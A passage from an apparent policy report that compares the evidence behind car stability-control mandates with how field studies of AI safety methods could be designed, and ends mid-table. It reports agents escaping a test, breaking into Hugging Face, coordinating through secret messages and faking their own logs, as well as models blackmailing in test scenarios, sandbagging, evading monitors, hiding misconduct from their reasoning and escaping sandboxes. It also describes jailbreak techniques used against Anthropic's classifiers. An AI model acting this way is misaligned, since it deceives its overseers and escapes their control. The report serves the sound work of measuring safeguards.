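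The campaign probably made a large difference, though nobody can say exactly how much of the rise it caused, because there is no way to observe Sweden without it. The Australian department suggests that difficult driving conditions also helped. ETSC found that Nordic buyers chose fewer very small cars, the class in which ESC was least common. But Sweden had icy roads before 2003 too, so they might explain why Swedes wanted ESC, but they do less to explain why the rate rose by 75 percentage points in four years. Carmakers also sold many of the same models elsewhere in Europe, where the average rate in 2007 was only about 50 percent.

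### Countries that moved more slowly

Denmark also reached 90 percent, but it used a tax incentive. Its car registration tax is one of the highest in Europe, and in 2003 it introduced a deduction for ESC. ETSC reports that fitment rose from 30 percent that year to 90 percent in 2008. The Danish Road Safety Council said the tax system strongly influenced what people bought.

Elsewhere the rates were much lower, although researchers everywhere could read the same studies. For 2007 and 2008, the Australian department gives 46 percent for the United States, 26 percent for South Korea, 25 percent for Japan and 5 percent for China. Japan is the clearest example of good evidence not being enough. Toyota's researchers had found a large benefit in Japanese crash records in 2003, but five years later three-quarters of new cars in Japan still lacked ESC.

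In Britain, nearly three in ten new cars had ESC in 2005, according to *Bosch celebrates 10 years of ESP* (2005) from SMMT, the motor industry's trade association. By about the start of 2009, ESC was standard on just over half, according to RoadSafe's *ESC Focus in New Car Crash Tests*. Small cars held the average down, and superminis such as the Ford Fiesta made up a third of British sales. RoadSafe's *ESC fitment rates rise ahead of 2011 deadline* reports that ESC was standard on 9 percent of superminis and an optional extra on another 5 percent.

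In Germany and France, too, small cars were less likely to have ESC. Just Auto's *Germany 81% of new cars sold with ESP*, from about 2009, reports that only 44 percent of small cars in Germany had it, against 81 percent of all new cars. In France the overall rate had fallen from 46 to 42 percent, largely because people were buying more small cars. The crash studies gave no reason to leave these cars out, and the first Swedish study had found a benefit in small front-wheel-drive cars. Price is the likelier reason, since a few hundred euros matters more to the buyer of a cheap car.

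Australia began adopting ESC late but then did so quickly. In November 2005 Tingvall called for ESC on every model sold there, and told GoAuto (*Control order*, 2005) that he was concerned by how little Australians seemed to know about it. The Australian rate was about 15 percent in 2006 and 60 percent by the middle of 2008. The rate in between is uncertain because the department's statement gives both 25 percent for 2007 and 48 percent for October 2007. The lower figure comes from a series based partly on sales data that ended in 2005, so it may be too low.

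Fleet buyers mattered in Australia too, where they bought about half of all new cars. The governments of Victoria and Queensland announced that they would require ESC in their fleets. Companies also tend to sell their cars after two or three years, so people who would not have paid for ESC on a new car can get it on a used one.

### The American rule

By 2006 NHTSA had been looking for a way to reduce rollovers for more than a decade. In 2001 it began publishing a rollover rating for each model, based on the vehicle's width and the height of its centre of gravity. Carmakers responded by widening some SUVs, but buyers still wanted high ground clearance and room for loads. More than 10,000 of the 33,000 vehicle occupants killed in 2004 died in rollovers. In 2005 Congress told the government to set performance standards that would reduce rollovers, "consistent with stability enhancing technologies",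 and to publish a proposal by October 2006.

NHTSA published its proposal to require ESC on light vehicles on 18 September 2006. The agency relied mainly on its own crash studies, which showed reductions in single-vehicle crashes of 34 percent for cars and 59 percent for SUVs. It estimated that ESC on every light vehicle would save 5,300 to 10,300 lives a year, and called this potentially the greatest benefit from any safety device since seat belts. Further studies from Europe, Japan and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had similar results.

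Carmakers had told NHTSA that summer that they planned to fit ESC to 71 percent of vehicles by the 2011 model year, so the 2007 analysis counts only the benefit of fitting it to the remaining 29 percent. It estimates that the rule would save 1,547 to 2,534 lives and prevent 46,896 to 65,801 injuries a year. ESC on every vehicle, compared with none, would save 5,319 to 9,611 lives a year, so NHTSA expected more than two-thirds of the benefit to come without the rule. This may understate the rule's effect, because Congress had already ordered a rollover standard when the carmakers reported their plans, and they may have been preparing for it.

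The rule would cost $985 million a year, or an average of $58 per vehicle ($90 for cars and $29 for light trucks). Light trucks cost less because almost all of them would already have anti-lock brakes. Heavier cars would also burn slightly more fuel, while fewer crashes would mean less damage and fewer traffic jams. To combine deaths and injuries, NHTSA counted each injury as a fraction of a death, and it gave less weight to benefits further in the future. It then calculated

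net cost per equivalent life = (equipment + fuel − damage and delay avoided) / equivalent lives saved

In the most favourable case, the net cost is 985 + 27 − 436 = $576 million. NHTSA's result of about $180,000 per life implies roughly 3,200 equivalent lives. In the least favourable case, the net cost is 985 + 22 − 247 = $760 million, and the result of about $448,000 per life implies roughly 1,700. NHTSA valued preventing a death at $3.75 million, so the rule looked well worth its cost in both cases. Its net benefits ranged from $5.6 billion to $11.4 billion.

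The margin was so wide that the decision did not depend on knowing the exact size of the effect. In the least favourable case, the lives saved were worth about $6.4 billion and the avoided damage and delay another $0.25 billion, against costs of $1 billion. The benefits could have been 85 percent smaller and still covered the costs. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn later found that the effect on rollovers was at most two-thirds of earlier estimates, but that finding alone would not have come close to reversing the decision.

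### Objections and the final timetable

Carmakers, suppliers, safety groups and members of the public commented on the proposal. Most of the comments were in favor of the standard, but there was disagreement about its details, including whether it should have an understeer test and how quickly it should take effect. Some commenters also discussed whether ESC should be compulsory or voluntary. Some of the eight individuals who commented objected to the cost, thought the technology was too new or feared that it would take control away from the driver in an emergency.

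NHTSA conceded one technical point by requiring less sideways movement in the swerve test from large vans and heavy pickups, because they respond slowly to the steering wheel by design. The carmakers wanted this easier requirement to start at 5,500 pounds (about 2,500 kg), but NHTSA set the threshold at 7,716 pounds (3,500 kg) because the lower one would have included minivans and midsize SUVs that could meet the normal requirement.

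It also made the timetable stricter. The table shows the share of each large manufacturer's light vehicles that had to comply.

| Production from | Proposed in 2006 | Final rule, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | 30% | 55% |
| September 2009 | 60% | 75% |
| September 2010 | 90% | 95% |
| September 2011 | 100% | 100% |

Companies that exceeded the requirement in one year could count the surplus toward a later year. Small manufacturers had until September 2011 to comply, and companies that complete or modify other firms' vehicles had until September 2012. The industry as a whole was ahead of schedule, with ESC on about 65 percent of vehicles in the 2009 model year, but LTVs were far above the required 55 percent and cars were below it.

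### Mandates in other countries

In June 2008 the United Nations body that sets vehicle standards adopted a technical regulation based on the American rule. That November it added similar requirements to its braking rules, applying from November 2011 to new models and from November 2013 to all new vehicles. These rules set performance standards for ESC in cars that have it, but each country decides whether to make it compulsory.

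The European Union required ESC on new models from November 2011 and on all new cars from November 2014, and expected it to save 2,000 to 2,500 lives a year. SWOV warned that the benefit in the Netherlands was unknown and might be smaller than elsewhere, because Dutch roads were already relatively safe.

Australia chose November 2011 and November 2013. Its case for a law was much weaker than the American one because carmakers already expected fitment to reach about 95 percent by 2014. The department estimated that a law would save 128 lives over thirty years, with benefits 1.6 times the costs, but only about 15 lives if fitment would reach 100 percent by 2015 or 2016 without one. It still recommended a law, partly because companies selling cheap cars could enter the market without ESC and partly because nothing else guaranteed that every system would work well enough.

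Some Australian states wanted an earlier start. The department refused because carmakers and suppliers worldwide didn't have enough engineers and factories to add ESC to more models. It also left out vans and utes (pickups). Australian research had focused on cars and SUVs, and the industry listed about 15 light commercial models that it would have to withdraw.

Many countries took much longer. In 2017 the United Nations set a target of having ESC on all vehicles by 2030. Global NCAP, which promotes car safety testing worldwide, found that only 13 members of the G20 group of large economies applied the UN rules. China, the largest producer of passenger cars, was not among them. Global NCAP estimated that requiring ESC throughout the G20 from 2020 would save about 42,000 lives by 2030.

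### Other reasons why ESC spread

ESC was cheap to add to a vehicle that already had anti-lock brakes, which probably helps explain why American LTVs gained it faster than cars. But a low price alone did not ensure wide adoption. SMMT reports that every new car in Britain had anti-lock brakes by 2005, but more than two-thirds still lacked ESC.

Rollovers had also become a public scandal in the United States. In 2000 Firestone recalled millions of tyres, many of them on Ford Explorers, after a series of fatal crashes in which tyres failed and SUVs overturned. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity would have given carmakers a reason to put ESC on SUVs first even if nobody had measured its effect. The American figures don't show whether carmakers were responding to that fear or to the studies. But the scandal doesn't explain adoption in Sweden or Denmark, where fitment rose fastest and ordinary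 cars gained ESC too.

Consumer ratings came too late to start the rise. The rating that NHTSA introduced in 2001 was based on a vehicle's width and centre of gravity, which ESC does not change. Euro NCAP made standard ESC a condition of its top rating only in February 2009, when nearly all new Swedish cars already had it. The condition did put pressure on companies that were behind. According to ETSC, after Euro NCAP assessed the Mitsubishi Lancer and Subaru Impreza, both companies promised to change which versions had ESC.

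Expected regulation is harder to rule out as an explanation. The Australian department thought it likely that carmakers' anticipation of new laws was at least part of the reason for much of the worldwide increase. That could account for some of the American rise after 2005. It explains Sweden's rise less well, because fitment there was over 90 percent by mid-2007, well before the EU settled on its dates. Anticipation is also not entirely separate from the evidence, since NHTSA used crash studies to justify the law that carmakers were anticipating.

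Anti-lock brakes spread to nearly every new car even though crash records showed little or no reduction in deaths, so carmakers and buyers will adopt a safety device without good evidence that it saves lives. Anti-lock brakes and ESC had both done well on the test track, but NHTSA indefinitely postponed a requirement for anti-lock brakes in 1996 and went ahead with one for ESC in 2007. (The ESC rule also made anti-lock brakes compulsory, because ESC needs them.) The crash data were the most important difference, although Congress had also ordered action on rollovers. The measured benefit of ESC therefore explains the American mandate better than it explains ESC's early sales.

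### What officials said had persuaded them

NHTSA cited the size of the effect in real crashes, especially rollovers, which accounted for a much larger share of deaths than of crashes. It put its own crash analysis first, followed by studies from other countries and then laboratory work. It also had two outsiders, Farmer and Tingvall, review that analysis (Dang's study). Farmer had reached similar results with a different method. Both reviewers knew the subject well, but both had already published findings in favour of ESC.

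The Australian department gave similar reasons. It wrote that regulation can be worthwhile even when voluntary adoption is high, if a technology's benefits "have been proven in real-world conditions". It cited the many studies from around the world and research on Australian crashes, and contrasted ESC with anti-lock brakes, for which a review had found no overall benefit.

It also discussed an earlier study by Scully and Newstead, which had found minor indications that cars with ESC had more collisions with other vehicles, perhaps because their drivers took more risks. The department judged that the strong results for single-vehicle crashes outweighed this.

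The precision of the estimates seems to have mattered less. The European Commission's road safety site cites the early Swedish estimate of 22 percent fewer crashes, although its margin of error was almost as large as the estimate. Nobody had run a randomised trial, and too few cars on the road had ESC for officials to point to a fall in national death totals. They acted on several imperfect studies that all found a large benefit in the crashes ESC was designed to prevent.

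## How a field study of an AI safety method could follow the same design

A company or government deciding whether to rely on an AI safety method could ask for the kind of evidence that persuaded officials to require ESC. This report proposes that comparison, which is not an established standard in AI research. AI systems are very unlike cars, but anyone who measures an AI safety method in everyday use will face most of the general problems that ESC researchers had to solve, such as separating the effect of a device from that of a newer car or a more careful driver.

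### What the study would need

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks by itself, such as paying invoices or updating a website. The agent sometimes logs in to accounts it has no permission to use. The developer adds a training stage to stop this and wants to know whether it works for real customers.

| Requirement | ESC studies | Study of the extra training |
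|---|---|---|
| A failure defined in advance | Running off the road, or a first-event rollover | Logging in to an account without permission |
| A record of which deployments had the method | The vehicle identification number, which gives the model and year | A log of which version of the agent did each task |
| Otherwise identical systems with and without it | The same car model before and after ESC became standard | The same agent with and without the training |
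| Failures the method should not affect | Being hit from behind at a red light | Tasks interrupted because an outside website was down |
| Events collected by someone other than the developer | Police reports | Reports from customers and from the owners of the accounts |
| Repetition by outsiders | Studies by governments, insurers and universities in several countries | Studies by researchers whom the developer does not employ or choose |

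Defining the failure first stops researchers from picking whichever result looks best. In Dang's data on fatal crashes, a leftover category of only 15 crashes showed a 142 percent increase, and a researcher who chose the outcome afterwards could have reported that as the main finding.

The study should still count other serious failures, because a safety method can replace one kind of failure with another, as anti-lock brakes seem to have done. For example, an agent that no longer uses other people's accounts might switch off a security setting instead. Researchers also need to count finished tasks, because an agent that refuses most of its work will seldom break into anything. NHTSA required cars to move sideways in its swerve test for a similar reason, since a car that hardly turns will not spin.

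The record has to cover each deployment, because developers can turn safeguards off. In the summer of 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity. A researcher who assumed that every OpenAI model ran with its usual safeguards would have wrongly counted this break-in as a failure of those classifiers.

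The hardest part is probably choosing failures that the method doesn't affect. Website outages are a good candidate because they are about equally likely to interrupt either version of the agent. But outages only reflect how much the agents work, not how risky their tasks are. Ordinary mistakes, such as copying a figure wrongly, depend more on the task, but the extra training might change those too. If the trained agent checks everything twice and makes fewer mistakes, the method will look less effective than it is. Researchers could run the analysis with each type of failure in turn as the comparison group, as Sivinski did for ESC.

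Outside reports matter because a developer may miss its own failures or not want to publish them. Hugging Face announced that it had detected the break-in five days before OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible. A victim has its own reasons to look for intruders, so its reports depend less on how well the developer monitors its agents.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this table are invented. It has the same layout as the ESC tables.

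| | Without the training | With the training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected failures (website outages) | 1,000 | 900 |
| Target failures (logins without permission) | 200 | 90 |

The outages suggest that the trained agents did about 10 percent less work. If the training had no effect, they should therefore have made about 180 logins without permission, but they made 90. The odds ratio is

(90/200) / (900/1,000) = 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5

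The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/1,000 + 1/900 + 1/200 + 1/90), or 0.135, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.38 to 0.65. The training appears to have halved the problem, and chance is very unlikely to explain the result.

### How the same table could arise without any benefit

Now suppose the training doesn't prevent any of these logins but makes them harder to find. This could happen if reviewers find most of the logins by reading the agents' written reasoning, and the training mainly teaches the agents to stop mentioning them. The trained agents make 180 logins without permission, reviewers notice half, and the table again shows 90.

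This is detection bias. If q₀ is the share of target failures that reviewers notice without the method and q₁ the share they notice with it, then

measured odds ratio = true odds ratio × q₁/q₀

In this case the true odds ratio is 1 and q₁/q₀ is 0.5. The confidence interval doesn't reflect this error, because it accounts only for chance. Collecting ten times as much data would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer.

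The bias can also hide a real benefit. A monitor that watches the agent may prevent half of the target failures and double the share of the remaining failures that reviewers notice. The measured odds ratio would then be 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the monitor would seem to have no effect.

ESC studies had much less trouble with this, because ESC does not make a rollover harder to detect once it has happened. The closest problem came from rollover curtain air bags, which could keep a crash out of the fatal crash data by saving everyone inside.

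Researchers can estimate q₀ and q₁ from failures that came to light some other way, such as through complaints from account owners. Suppose they collect 100 such failures for each version of the agent, and reviewers had independently noticed 80 from the version without the training but only 40 from the version with it. Dividing 0.5 by 40/80 gives a corrected odds ratio of 1.0. The 95 percent interval widens to about 0.69 to 1.45, because the correction has its own margin of error. The correction also assumes that owners and reviewers don't both miss the same well-hidden failures, which may well be false.

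### What is easier than with cars

An AI developer can assign customers to the two versions at random. Nobody did this for ESC, and af Wåhlberg and Dorn's main complaint was that drivers had chosen their own cars. Random assignment prevents customers from choosing their version, and if both versions run in the same weeks, it also removes most of the differences between older and newer products. The Munich taxi trial took years, but a busy AI service might collect enough common failures in days.

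Assigning each agent separately would be a mistake if the agents can communicate. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, OpenAI's agents left secret messages for one another on a message board. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. If half of those agents had received extra training, the others could still have passed them instructions, which would have shrunk the difference between the groups. Assigning whole customers, or whole groups of agents that work together, reduces this problem.

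Researchers should also count an attack by 700 agents as one event. In the invented example, suppose the 200 logins came from 20 incidents of ten agents each, and the 90 logins from nine such incidents. The odds ratio is still 0.5, but the 95 percent interval now runs from about 0.23 to 1.10, so the data no longer rule out that the method has no effect.

A filter against misuse can look better in such a study than it is. Someone whose request the filter blocks can open another account and may land in the group without the filter, which adds a failure to that group.

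The other big advantage is that a developer can record every task, whereas police do not know how far cars travel without crashing. The developer can therefore use the unaffected failures as a check on the comparison instead of a substitute for mileage. If both groups did equal amounts of similar work according to the logs, the gap between 1,000 and 900 outages would be suspicious, since chance would produce one that large only about 2 percent of the time. Perhaps the two groups had different customers, or one group's log was missing entries.

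The logs have to come from software that the agents cannot alter. Mission Local reports that the agents in the OpenAI case faked parts of their own activity logs.

### What is harder than with cars

Carmakers usually sold a model for several years without major changes, and Kahane could use up to three model years on each side of the switch to ESC. AI developers may replace a model within months, and a training technique that worked on one model might not work on the next. Researchers could make a separate comparison for each release and then combine the results, much as Kahane did for 59 car models. A similar odds ratio in every release would be some reason to expect the same in the next one.

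Developers also tend to add several safeguards at once. Kahane could drop vehicles that gained curtains and ESC together because plenty of others remained. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so dropping every release that gained two safeguards might leave nothing to study. A developer can instead test two new safeguards by random assignment to four groups, which get neither safeguard, only the first, only the second, or both. Comparing the groups shows what each safeguard does and whether they work better together.

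One objection is that such a study withholds a safeguard that might prevent harm. ESC researchers never had to withhold ESC, because carmakers were already selling cars without it. A developer could instead introduce the method in stages, giving it to a randomly chosen half of its customers a month before the rest. This seems reasonable when failures are easy to reverse, but even a month's delay is much harder to defend for a safeguard against helping someone build a biological weapon.

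A trial also cannot measure a method's effect on the worst failures, because they are too rare or have never happened. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a method halves the rate of a failure, a trial with equal groups needs about 49 failures in the group without the method and 24 or 25 in the group with it. If the failure happens once in 10 million tasks without the method, the trial needs about 980 million tasks in total. A service that handles 10 million tasks a day would need over three months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

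Researchers could instead count milder failures of the same kind, but a method that prevents those may not prevent severe ones. Anti-lock brakes, for example, prevented many crashes but hardly any fatal ones. Similarly, a training technique that stops an agent from borrowing a colleague's password may do little to prevent a determined break-in.

The largest practical obstacle may be that the data are private. Dang, Farmer and the Michigan researchers used police crash files, so they could check one another's results without asking a carmaker. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. OpenAI also limited them to activity from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They could show what the agents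 did, but not whether a given safeguard reduced that activity.

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, a difficulty the ESC researchers never faced because a skid does not react to being measured. A good test result might therefore show only how the model behaves when it recognises that it is being tested. This makes field data more valuable for AI than it was for ESC, but only if researchers collect the data without changing what the model sees. A study that sends agents obviously artificial tasks has the same problem as a test, even if it runs on a customer's computers.

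### State incident reports compared with FARS

FARS, the US record of fatal crashes, was so useful because it covers every make of car, identifies each vehicle's model and year, and includes the comparison crashes as well as those stability control is meant to prevent. AI has no equivalent, though three state laws create something slightly similar.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The definition, in the copy of the Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers four kinds of event:

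- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
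- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The bill text from the New York State Senate uses the same definition, and Arnold and Llerena report that the Illinois law does too. Developers will have 72 hours to report an event in New York and have 15 days in California. In both states, a report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. Neither state requires the model's version or the safeguards in use.

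Few events will qualify. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the four kinds require actual harm, and they doubt that the Hugging Face break-in met every condition of the fourth. A California official told a hearing in August 2026 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". FARS also has a high threshold, because it only includes crashes in which someone dies, but there are tens of thousands of those on American roads each year.

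In California and New York, the public will not see the reports that do arrive. Californian developers file theirs through a confidential portal, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot get them through records requests and that even the copies sent to legislators may be redacted. California will produce yearly summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028, but the figures will be anonymous and combined, so nobody could use them to separate models with a safeguard from models without it.

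State officials could in principle do the analysis themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence and let government bodies check what companies claim about their safety practices. Incident reports alone will not be enough, because they contain only target failures and so could fill at most the bottom row of the invented table. The top row, or a count of tasks, would have to come from the developers' logs.

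The laws in California and New York also require large developers to publish a report with each new model, summarising the model's risk assessments and the steps taken under the company's safety framework. If incident reports named the model, officials could look up some of its safeguards in the developer's report, much as Dang used a car's model and year to tell whether it had stability control. Officials would still miss cases like the Hugging Face break-in, in which the developer had turned a safeguard off.

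### Public incident databases

Anyone can read the public databases, but their coverage is much less complete. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes two of the main ones, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and AIAAIC, which also covers controversies. Both draw mainly on news and trade media. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 657 incidents in AIID and 905 in AIAAIC in May 2024. Anyone can submit an incident to either database, but reporting is voluntary and brings no reward. Reviewers check each submission before publication.

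Detection bias is a serious problem for a count that depends on journalists. They probably write more about famous companies and may lose interest in a type of failure once it becomes familiar. If coverage of unauthorised logins halved from one year to the next, a safety method introduced in between would seem to have halved the logins.

The entries also contain little about the systems involved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that such databases mostly hold high-level information, enough to sort incidents into broad types. The monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adds details such as the harm, its severity and the country. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) notes that AIAAIC, unlike AIID, has a field for the AI application's name. The paper proposes a standard set of fields that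 includes the version. The version field would be the closest equivalent to a vehicle identification number, if developers also published which safeguards each version had.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is probably the most detailed of these projects on how agents fail. It requires fields on the mechanism of each failure and marks them as missing when there is no evidence. These fields would help a researcher decide whether a given safety method should have prevented an incident. They would not necessarily show whether the method was running, and a researcher could not tell from disclosed incidents alone how many tasks went well.

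### What better reports would ask

European incident reports may contain more detail. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and the third draft of the Act's code of practice calls for the reports to include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. The reports go to the authorities, so outsiders may not be able to use them.

New York could require more information without a new law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the state's new AI office can issue regulations requiring "post-critical safety incident information". California would probably need legislation. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), by the Governor of California, recommends wider incident reporting and compulsory independent testing during training, development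 and deployment, but these are only proposals.

Arnold and Llerena list questions they think OpenAI should answer about the Hugging Face break-in. Two of these questions would be especially useful to answer in every incident report: how the system's safeguards differed from the public version's, and how and when the company detected the problem. The first answer would help a researcher put the incident in the right column of the table. The second would help show whether a safeguard had changed how many failures people notice.

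## What test and deployment data on AI safety methods show so far

Much of the published evidence on AI safety methods comes from developers' own tests, as it did for ESC before 2003. Some developers have also measured how their methods perform in real conversations, and in 2026 Anthropic and the British government published detailed accounts of failures.

### Paying people to defeat a filter

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a filter to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filter's two parts, both AI models trained to recognise harmful text. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the reply as the main model writes it and can stop it partway.

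Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of the safeguards and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent interval 3,242 to 7,417). None got all ten test questions answered in at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

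That version also refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more lenient one and ran automated tests of it on attacks that were not in its training data. The filter cut the share of these attacks that Claude did not refuse from 86 percent to under 5 percent, a reduction of at least 94 percent. On real traffic, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

The automated test compares the same model with and without the filter, much as the Iowa simulator study compared drivers with and without ESC. Both share a weakness, because the researchers chose the test situations. The two headline results also come from different filters. People spent thousands of hours attacking the strict filter, but the low refusal rate was measured on the lenient one.

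Unlike stability control, AI safety methods also face attackers who learn. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that further attacks on the older design produced four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours' work. Some attackers scattered a forbidden question through harmless-looking computer code. Others told the model to answer in riddles or code words, so that the reply looked innocent to a classifier that could not see the request. The new design therefore checks the request and reply together.

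The table compares the designs. A serious weakness is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | Attack queries | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, with separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| New, reading request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| New, with a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

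Weaknesses per query is a rate like crashes per kilometre, and it was about half as high for the new designs as for the older one. The two new designs together had 7 weaknesses in 795,000 queries, for a ratio of 0.47 to the older design's rate, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.19 to 1.18. The counts are so small that chance could explain the whole difference. Dang's estimate for fatal rollovers of cars also rested on small counts, but it clearly ruled out the possibility of no effect.

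The designs also protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much. They changed the questions and the rewards for the design whose first check takes little compute. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for that design, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The methods people use to get past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74 percent to 49 percent in one case and 32 percent in the other. A filter that forces people to use these methods may therefore reduce harm even when they get past it.

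The final version adds a check on the main model's internal activity. Attackers spent over 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. The team also ran it in "shadow deployment", where it checked real traffic without blocking anything, and it flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges.

Shadow deployment shows what a filter would have done to a request that went ahead without it. In this respect it is better than anything ESC researchers had, because nobody can replay a real skid with ESC switched on. But the 0.05 percent figure measures only how often the filter would interrupt people, not how many of those people were dangerous or whether fewer of them got help with a weapon.

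### Training models not to deceive

Some methods change the model itself. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, studies a method that trains a model to reason about written principles against covert action before it acts. In tests unlike those used in training, the method cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. *When AIs Scheme* (2026) credits this paper and one other with changing the debate about deceptive AI.

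The comparison is close to the ESC ideal because it tests the same model with and without the training. But the trained models also showed more awareness of being tested, and the team found that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer. Some of the 97 percent reduction may therefore not occur outside the laboratory.

The comparison behind Anthropic's work on blackmail is weaker. According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail or other misconduct in up to 96 percent of some 2025 test scenarios, set in a simulated company that might replace it. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports the company's claim that it has completely removed this behaviour from newer models. But those models differ from Opus 4 in many ways besides the training aimed at blackmail, so comparing them is like comparing a car with ESC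 to an older generation without it.

Fixing one failure may also leave others in place. In July 2026 Anthropic described cases in which models altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human who was acting for them.

### How much recognising a test could matter

Newer models seem to suspect tests much more often. In pre-release testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses the problem.

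A model can consider that it may be in a test without believing it or behaving differently because of it. Anthropic has a narrower measure, based on the model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) reports that awareness of a test shaped some choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

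A simple formula shows how large the problem could be. Let w be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, a its failure rate in those runs and u its failure rate in the others. Then

measured failure rate = w × a + (1 − w) × u

In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, so a is zero and u, the rate when it doesn't recognise the test, is the measured rate divided by (1 − w). If the measured rate is 1 percent, u would be 1.75 percent with a w of 0.43 and 25 percent with a w of 0.96.

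Growing awareness of being tested can also look like progress. If w rises from 0.32 to 0.43 and nothing else changes, the measured failure rate in this worst case falls by 16 percent. That is too little to explain o3's drop from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, which awareness alone could produce only if w rose from zero to about 0.97. Such a rise is far-fetched for most 2025 models, but less so for a model that considers whether it is being tested in 96 percent of its runs. The same drop in a 2026 model would therefore be weaker evidence that the safety method worked.

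Apollo Research (2026) explains that evaluators detect this awareness mainly by reading the model's written reasoning. That works only if the reasoning is complete.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Mistakes in training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a technical error at Anthropic made rewards depend partly on a model's private reasoning in 8 percent of training episodes. This could teach the model to leave misconduct out of its reasoning, which would cause detection bias, as in the invented example of unauthorised logins.

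A model may also be able to hide its abilities. The same paper cites OpenAI's finding that its Astra model, when prompted to, could deliberately do badly in tests and evade monitors designed to detect this.

AISI, which is independent of the developers, has tested models for cheating, meaning reaching a goal by unintended or unauthorised means. All the models tried to cheat, often without mentioning it in their reasoning, and they did not reliably admit it when asked.

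Researchers can watch a model's actions instead, but this also has limits. In one AISI experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

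The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If those refusals count as successes for safety, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. A fair comparison with an earlier model would also need that model's refusal rate. Otherwise, a training method that makes a model refuse more often could look useless, or even harmful, because the refusals are left out of the calculation.

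Monitors still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, but this may not last. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. A monitor that does well on one model therefore needs to be tested again on the next.

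### Measurements on real ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is closer to a field study. It gives estimates from real traffic, ratings by clinicians and results from automated tests for a 3 October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, which was meant to improve responses to people in distress. The paper came out just over three weeks after the update, whereas ESC had no field study for its first eight years.

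The table shows reductions in replies that fell short of what OpenAI wanted. The last row is this report's own calculation from the published pass rates.

| Evidence and comparison | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
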